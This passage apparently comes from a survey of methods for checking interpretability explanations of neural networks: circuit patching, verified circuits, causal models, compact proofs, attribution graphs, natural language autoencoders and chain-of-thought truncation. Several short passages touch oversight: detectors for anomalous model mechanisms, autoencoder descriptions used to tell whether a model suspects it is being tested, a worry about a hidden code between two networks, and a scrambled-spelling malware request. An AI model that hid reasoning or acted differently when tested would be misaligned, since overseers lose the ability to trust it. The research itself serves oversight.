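Whereas masking changes a model's input, patching changes its internal activations. Researchers use patching to test explanations called circuits, which attribute an output to particular parts of the network. These parts may be neurons or filters in an image classifier, or attention heads in a language model. If the circuit produces the output, changing the rest of the network should make little difference.

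### Testing a circuit by patching

The most studied circuit is in the language model GPT-2. When the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it should predict "Mary". Wang and others manually identified a set of attention heads that seemed to do this. To test the circuit, they ran the model on such sentences and replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages from sentences that mention three different people. The averages preserve what all the sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but not which name occurs twice.

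Let $M$ be the full model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and $F$ the same difference after patching. Wang and others calculated

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \times 100$$

over many sentences and obtained 87%, where 100% means that the circuit matches the full model on average.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test on the same circuit with small changes to the method. When they patched the connections between components instead of whole components, the score rose, and its median was well over 100% in the version closest to Wang and others' hypothesis. The score fell when they took the replacement activations from one other sentence instead of an average, and also when they patched every word position.

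Miller and colleagues show why the patch matters with a tiny transformer, built from hand-written code instead of trained, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing that connection's activation with the one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Replacing the activation with zeros deletes the positions, so under that patch the circuit does need the connection. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of inputs is undefined until someone specifies the patch. For GPT-2, patching with zeros tests for everything involved in producing a name, while patching with averages tests only the choice between two names.

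### Right on average

The formula compares averages, so errors on different sentences can cancel out. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 3 points on each of two sentences, while the circuit favours it by 0 on one and 6 on the other. Both average 3 points, so the score is 100% even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence.

Miller and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2's circuit, where scores for individual sentences varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely favoured either name. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences, and recommend that researchers also report the worst case. Some circuits don't match the model even on average. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive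 Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

A developer can test a circuit on the specific sentence she cares about instead of relying on an average over many inputs. This takes one run of the full model and one of the patched model, so it is feasible for large models. But the result applies only to that sentence and those patched values.

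A good match on familiar inputs is also weak evidence of a match on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "([])[]", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified an attention layer by compressing its keys and queries, as researchers often do to make a model easier to interpret. With the keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's.

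Another simplification made each position attend only to its best match. This version agreed with the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained larger models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages.

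For the bracket models, one could easily check whether an input's pattern occurred in training and whether its brackets nest more than 10 deep. These checks would help predict where the simplified model fails, but would not guarantee that it succeeds elsewhere. They are possible only because Friedman and colleagues designed the data and knew which differences to look for, and nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text.

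### Proving a match around an input

A neural-network verifier can extend a match at one input to a region around it. Suppose a model computes

$$f(x) = 2x + \max(0,\, x-1)$$

and a proposed circuit keeps only the $2x$, with the other term patched to 0. At $x = 0.9$ the two agree exactly. At 1.2 they differ by 0.2. If the user tolerates an error of 0.1, the circuit matches the model at every input within 0.2 of 0.9, but not in any larger interval around it.

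Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove such claims for image networks. Let $G$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit and $\bar C$ the remaining components, which they patch to fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust over a region $\mathcal{Z}$ with tolerance $\delta$ if

$$\text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

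The region consists of boxes around chosen inputs, in which every input value can change by up to a given radius.

Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the two networks being compared into a single doubled network. Both halves receive the same input. One half is the full model, and the other is a copy with everything outside the circuit patched. The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$.

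A similar construction tests the circuit against a range of patched values. The circuit runs on a fixed input $x$, while the full model runs on an input $z$ that can vary over a region. Components outside the circuit take their values from the full model's run on $z$. The circuit is patching-robust if the verifier proves that, for every $z$ in the region, the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the model's output on $x$. This partly answers Miller and colleagues' objection, because the result no longer depends on a single choice of patch, although it still depends on the region chosen for $z$.

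Hadad and colleagues find a circuit with the deletion algorithm that Wu and colleagues used on pixels, but they apply it to the network's components. They keep each removal only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches the model.

### How large the proved circuits are

The table shows the results for input-robustness. The smallest network, TaxiNet, steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the runway. Each circuit had to match the model around three inputs at once, and the sizes and times are averages. The last two columns describe circuits found by the same algorithm without a verifier. That version compared the circuit with the model only at the three inputs themselves.

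| Network | Components | Radius | Tolerance | Size of proved circuit | Time | Size of unproved circuit | Unproved circuits that held over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 19% |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 47% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 28% |
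| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 10% |

The unproved circuits took less than a second each but usually failed somewhere in the region. On average, adding one to three components was enough to obtain a proof.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because three points are a very small sample. Testing a few hundred random points in each box, or searching for the worst one, might have produced much better circuits. Hadad and colleagues' claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits is also too strong. The networks are continuous, so a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at one input is also within it at all sufficiently close inputs. When the researchers reduced the radius for photographs from 0.015 to 0.007, 74% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance.

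Larger regions need larger circuits. For digits, a radius of 0.05 increased the average circuit size to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and for TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 required nearly all 8 filters. When a circuit includes almost the whole network, the user learns very little from a proof that the two match.

The tolerances are also generous. For the three classifiers, they apply only to the score of the correct class. If the other scores stay the same, a change of 2 in that score multiplies the odds of the class by about 7, so the circuit could predict a different class from the model. Hadad and colleagues tried a stricter comparison on the digits, in which none of the ten scores could differ by more than 4, and the circuits then needed 28 neurons on average.

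Of the circuits found by patching in zeros or average values, between 33% and 63% were patching-robust, meaning that they held over the whole range of patched values, depending on the network and the patch. These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for photographs. The circuits proved to be patching-robust for photographs contained 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each.

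For digits, the proved circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found with zeros. They can be smaller even though the test is stricter, because values from nearby inputs are close to the components' actual values, whereas zeros may not be. If the region shrinks to the input itself, every component outside the circuit keeps its actual value, and even an empty circuit passes. In an experiment that combined both kinds of robustness, Hadad and colleagues obtained one empty circuit, which they excluded. The range of patched values therefore has to be wide enough for the test to be informative. Wang and others took their patches from sentences about different people, a much larger change than slightly altering an image.

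This method can check an explanation on a single input. A developer can look for a circuit around the image she wants explained, or use the verifier to check whether an existing circuit matches the model there. Checking an existing circuit takes only one query, and Hadad and colleagues usually limited queries to 45 seconds. Proofs for other images will rarely help, since two photographs hardly ever agree to within 0.015 at every pixel. As with sufficient features, the main obstacle is network size, and the digit network has only 10,479 parameters.

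### Several circuits can be exactly right

A proof that a circuit matches the model doesn't rule out a different circuit that matches equally well. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the operation XOR (written $\oplus$), which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

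Its output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the output is always $x_2$.

The circuit $\{v_1\}$ gives the right output for every input when the other components are set to 0. So does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These circuits have no component in common. The first suggests that the network copies $x_2$, while the second suggests that it recovers $x_2$ by combining two other values. Three more pairs work in the same way.

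Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "smallest", each stricter than the one above it in this table.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the match | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
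| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit matches | $\{v_1\}$ |

The deletion algorithm can get stuck at the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the match, but removing both doesn't, because they cancel, and the algorithm tries only single removals. Hadad and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break a match. They also show that this condition holds if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the region for patched values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of patched values from different inputs is possible.

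Finding the smallest possible circuit takes more computation. Their method resembles La Malfa and colleagues' search for the smallest sufficient set of words, but instead of counterexamples it collects groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. The digit network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, so each image took thousands of queries. Stopping at groups of three gives only a lower limit on the smallest circuit's size, but in some cases the deletion algorithm's circuit was exactly that size, so no smaller one exists.

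Even the smallest circuit need not be the one that produced the output. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ leaves out $v_2$, but setting $v_2$ to 0 in the full XOR network changes the output whenever $x_1$ is 1.

A different patch can change the number of correct circuits. If all the patched values come from one other input, they still cancel, and all five minimal circuits remain correct. If each value can come from a different input, they no longer cancel, and any circuit that omits one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ fails. The only minimal circuit is then the one that contains all of $v_1$ to $v_5$.

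More than one circuit can pass this stricter test. Suppose the complaint model that needs only one of its two words detects each word with a separate component. On a message with both words, either component is enough, whatever value the other takes. Proofs about circuits therefore have the same limit as proofs about sufficient features.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A circuit identifies components without describing what they compute. A causal model, in this field, is a more ambitious explanation, a short algorithm whose intermediate steps are supposed to correspond to activations in the network. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) study a small version of GPT-2 that they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds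 the third.

To test this, they look for a part of the network's activations that could hold the first sum. They run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 but replace that part with its value from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If that part holds the first sum, the network should now compute 6 + 4 and answer 10. Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis's faithfulness by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. This measure tests an internal step, so it comes closer than a comparison of outputs to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

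In the early layers, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added them all. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was right for some swaps and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an accuracy of 70% would mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

They respond by using different hypotheses for different inputs. The network might start with the first two numbers on some inputs and with the last two on others. Where no hypothesis works, they fall back on the trivial one that the network computes the total, which is always accurate but doesn't describe the steps. They define the strength of a combined explanation as the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial hypothesis, so strength is a form of coverage. Requiring higher accuracy usually leaves more inputs unexplained.

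A second task, evaluating logical formulas, has only 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect accuracy, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so the requirement no longer distinguished between them.

At perfect accuracy, this amounts to checking each input, because every swap between inputs in the same group gives the predicted answer. At lower accuracy, the average can again hide inputs that fail. In a group of 100 inputs, five could fail every swap and the accuracy would still be just over 90%.

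The method is also hard to apply to a new input. It assigns inputs to groups from the results of all possible swaps, about a million per hypothesis for the addition task. The groups are lists of inputs, with no rule, such as "the first number is at most 3", for classifying an input outside the list. A developer could instead score a single input by testing it against many others, but for ordinary language she could try only a sample of the possible swaps.

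### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

Understanding a network's algorithm can also shorten a proof about its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average. Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences proves its accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

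The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most attention. Gross and colleagues use this explanation to avoid checking every sequence. Their proof assumes worst-case values for any part of the computation that the explanation doesn't account for, so a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weak but never false.

One proof that uses some of this structure takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof, which relies more heavily on the explanation, takes $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantees weaken because worst-case bounds on small unexplained errors accumulate, much as curvature bounds grow when combined layer by layer. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation a key challenge for the approach, and their models have only one layer.

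*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess explanations obtained by other methods, since accurate explanations allow tighter guarantees and simple ones allow shorter proofs. The result is a grade for the explanation over a whole distribution of inputs, not a check on one input. If a proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, the model is wrong on at most 4.7% of sequences, but we can't tell from the guarantee which ones.

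Errors seem more likely when the two largest numbers are close together. According to the explanation, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number receives over 200,000 times as much attention as one that is 10 smaller, but only 3.4 times as much as one that is 1 smaller. The gap between the two largest numbers would be easy to check on a single input, but using it as a condition would require a separate proof that the model is right whenever the gap is large enough.

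### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Suppose a developer has a circuit that matched a large language model well on the sentences she tested, and she wants to know whether it also applies to a new one. She might be able to find out with mechanistic anomaly detection, which compares the model's internal activations on the new input with those on a reference set and flags the input if they differ substantially. If the reference set contains inputs on which the circuit matched, a flag would be a warning that the model may be using a different mechanism.

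Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors to help people supervise models that are sensitive to factors the supervisors don't know about. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

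A detector classifies individual inputs and doesn't need a verifier. But like the p-value for a masked text, the absence of a flag shows only that the detector found nothing unusual. The detector could miss a different mechanism whose activations look normal, or flag an input that looks strange for some other reason even though the model uses the same mechanism. Before relying on a detector, the developer would have to measure how often the circuit fails on inputs that the detector doesn't flag.

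## Error measured on each prompt: attribution graphs and text descriptions of activations

An anomaly detector can flag a prompt, but it doesn't show what the model computed on it. Other methods rebuild part of a large language model's activity from pieces that people can read, and measure how much of that activity the rebuilt version misses. Researchers can calculate this error for any prompt, but they could use it as a condition for trusting an explanation only if explanations with smaller errors were more often right.

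### A readable substitute for the neurons

Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a substitute for the neurons. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process it at each token. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, reproduces the MLPs' outputs using a large dictionary of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are units inside the transcoder, not properties of the input. Researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might be called "the word Digital" and another "say a word starting with D".

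The largest dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million learned features, with about 235 active per token. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLPs' activity was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their recorded values. The corrected model gives exactly the original's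 output on that prompt.

An attribution graph shows how this version reaches its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active learned features, the recorded errors and the possible outputs. If a source $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to a later node $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges into a learned feature add up to its total input. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. These pathways combine to give 95.

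### Two scores for what is missing

An error node affects later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced the error. To measure how much depends on such nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. The matrix $A$ now holds these shares. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and the sum over all paths between each pair of nodes is

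$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that affect the output most.

Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one learned feature and 20% from an error node. That feature receives half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The token accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence on the output, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is higher, (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67, because it counts the feature's contribution to the output as explained even though half of the feature's own input is not.

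For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", one graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers prune them. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Pruning the graph to 55 nodes reduced its completeness to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 nodes reduced its completeness to 0.58. The simplified diagrams that most readers see contain even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

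A low score can be a useful warning. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the request. Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### An exact match that predicts nothing

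The corrected model reproduces the original's output however bad the transcoder is, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. Suppose part of a model computes $3x$. The prompt sets $x$ to 2, so the true output is 6. If $x$ rises to 3, the true output is 9. The table compares three substitutes for this part, each with its error at $x = 2$ added back as a constant.

| Substitute | Error at 2 | Corrected output at 2 | Predicted output at 3 |
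|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $x + 4$ | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| always 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three are exactly right at 2 and wrong at 3. The match on the prompt is therefore no evidence for the graph, just as Golden's matrices could reproduce an output without predicting the effect of a change. A small error isn't enough either. At 2, $2x$ needs a correction and $x + 4$ doesn't, but $2x$ predicts the change more accurately.

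Training makes a substitute like $x + 4$ less likely, because it would be wrong on most other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues hope the transcoder will learn the right mechanisms because it is trained on varied text and must match every layer, not only the final output. They acknowledge that neither condition guarantees this, so they test the graphs by intervention.

### Changing the original model

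In an intervention, researchers change a learned feature's contribution inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. In the addition example, 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36. The model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they instead suppressed the features for the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size, but it didn't fully explain the new answers.

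Some of these tests could hardly fail. An edge in the graph is a linear effect with fixed weights, so changing one feature changes the next almost by construction. The real test is whether the change reaches the features after that. Ameisen and colleagues also tend to change several features at once and to report the layer where the effect is largest. They often have to set features to negative values, not just zero, to change the output much, which suggests that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

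For a more systematic test, they switched off, one at a time, every learned feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared each feature's influence on later features, according to the graph, with the size of the actual effect. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which effects are large, but the measure doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

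A stricter test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they generally improve the completeness and replacement scores. Across dictionaries, then, better scores don't always come with better predictions, but the relationship across prompts could be different.

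### What the scores don't count

The scores take the frozen attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well even if the important computation happened in the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features that respond to the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The interventions also keep attention frozen, so they wouldn't expose this omission.

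Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, and no error node represents them. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and their inactivity can help explain why the model answers a question.

People can also mislabel learned features, which introduces error. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature "sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Changing the label would make the explanation true or false without affecting either score.

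The cross-layer transcoder's main advantage, a simpler graph, can also hide a mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a long chain of Copenhagen features, some of which interact with Denmark features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the interactions if the original model does use them.

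### Describing an activation in words

Attribution graphs take considerable time to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead describes activations in English. The method uses two adapted copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation at one token in one layer and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

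If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores are averages over many activations, but a user could also calculate the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ for a single token of her own prompt.

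The descriptions seem to contain real information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme.

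The descriptions also contain many false statements about the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. As reconstruction (measured by FVE) improved during training, the descriptions became more informative on tasks where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

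### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argued that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description claims that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate a state and that the state represents a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the error. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it is scored on how close it brings the reconstructed vector to the original, whether or not it is true.

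An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this argument. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims reliably. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the error measures closeness instead of truth. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error could expose a false account of the model's reasoning.

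The words could also serve as a private code between the two networks. This worry is realistic because some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both networks on ordinary summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. A code based on meaning could survive these changes. For example, if "a king" stood for something unrelated to kings, "un roi" could stand for it too.

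*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments, when autoencoders started with plausible descriptions, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. When they started with implausible ones, it rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. An implausible description might say that a baking recipe is about dogs. The post doesn't call such a description false, because it could conceivably be true of the underlying computation. The results suggest that the starting point matters more than the reward for reconstruction, but the post leaves open whether they would hold at larger scale.

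### A check that could refute the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had conceded much of this in May 2026, writing that nothing in the training objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They recommended treating descriptions as hypotheses, and they corroborated their case studies with other methods. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

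This is a good defence of the method as a source of ideas, but independent evidence is hardest to find where a description would be most valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the results would be the same if the activation only recorded that a prompt looked artificial. The objection seems right, because the experiments show that some internal state distinguishes the two situations, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

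The critique therefore calls for an independent check that could refute the description and that the verbaliser could not have adapted to during training. It proposes editing the explanatory part of a description and steering the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction, as in the rhyming experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the low error is not evidence for that part. If it does, researchers can test whether the model behaves as the edited description predicts.

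This check needs a control, because a push towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". Researchers could apply the same push where the description mentions no planned rhyme. If it worked equally well there, its success in the first case would not be evidence that the description was right.

### From an error score to a tested condition

At present, a low error on a prompt is evidence that the learned features or the text description carry most of the information in the activations on that prompt. It isn't enough to predict what would happen if the prompt or the activations changed. A high error calls for more caution, because the explanation leaves out much of the activity.

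Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, but they compared features within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so it doesn't show whether graphs with higher completeness scores predict interventions better. If the graphs predicted 80% of interventions correctly on every prompt, whether completeness was 0.5 or 0.9, they would be fairly reliable, but the score wouldn't help anyone decide which graph to trust.

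To test whether the scores indicate faithfulness, researchers would need to compare several hundred prompts, recording the scores and each graph's predictions for a fixed number of interventions. They should choose the interventions by a rule set in advance, favouring effects that pass through several features, because direct effects are almost bound to appear. They would then run the interventions on the original model without freezing attention and calculate the share of correct predictions for each prompt. If that share rises with the score, the score contains information about faithfulness.

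Researchers could turn the relationship into a condition by choosing a minimum score on some of the prompts and testing it on others. Suppose a prompt passes if at least 90% of the predictions for it are correct, and 59 new prompts above the minimum score all pass. The researchers could then conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar prompts above the minimum would fail. The condition's coverage is the share of all prompts that score above the minimum. The result would apply only to the model, dictionary, and kinds of prompt and intervention tested.

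Researchers could already attempt this on open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, computes attribution graphs with error nodes and lets users set learned features to any value. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* sets out a plan to report the effects of interventions alongside graph metrics for the small model Gemma-2-2B, using short factual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one H100 graphics processor takes about 210 hours for a model of that size and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Developers do this training once and can then produce graphs for many prompts.

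For natural language autoencoders, the same experiment would compare the squared error at a token with the success of edits to its description. Steering worked only about half the time in the rhyming example, so there would be many failures for a useful score to predict. But the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a long conversation, a user would therefore have to choose which tokens to check, and might miss the one where the decisive step happened.

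## Written reasoning on problems the model cannot solve without it

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many people treat this chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. A chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model reads it before producing the answer, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes the model's activations from outside.

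A model may ignore the reasoning it writes. When asked for 2 + 2, it could write three steps and then give the answer it would have given without them. But if it can't reach the answer without writing out steps, the text must be part of the computation. Anyone who can run the model and control its reasoning text can test whether it needs the steps for a particular question, so this could serve as a condition on individual inputs.

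### Testing a single question

Suppose a developer asks a model for 37 × 48, and it writes "37 × 50 = 1,850. 37 × 2 = 74. 1,850 − 74 = 1,776." To find out whether it needed these steps, she makes it answer with none of them, then with only the first, and so on. She might get these results:

| Steps available | Probability of answering 1,776 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| the first | 0.30 |
| the first two | 0.94 |
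| all three | 0.96 |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this truncation test. *LIFT* (2025) expresses it as a score for each step $i$:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the steps. A high score means the model needed step $i$ or something after it. In the example, the score is 2.8 for the first step and 0.02 for the third, so the model needed some of the text but could have done the subtraction without writing it down.

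The condition holds if the model is unlikely to reach the answer without the written reasoning and likely to reach it with the reasoning. Both parts are necessary. If the model usually fails even after writing, its answer may be a guess unconnected to what it wrote.

The developer should cut off the written reasoning before the answer first appears, because otherwise she may only learn that the model can copy it. If the model gives the right answer a low probability without any reasoning, that doesn't prove it can't answer directly. If its training always included reasoning, an empty reasoning section is an unfamiliar input, and a different prompt might get the right answer. Finding one reliable way to get the answer without reasoning refutes the claim that the model needs it, but no number of failed attempts proves that claim.

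Altering a step can reveal more than deleting it. If the developer changes 74 to 84 and the model answers 1,766, it has evidently subtracted the altered number. Lanham and colleagues used a question in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. This test can miss a model's dependence on its written reasoning, because a model that notices and corrects the mistake will give its original answer even though it read the text.

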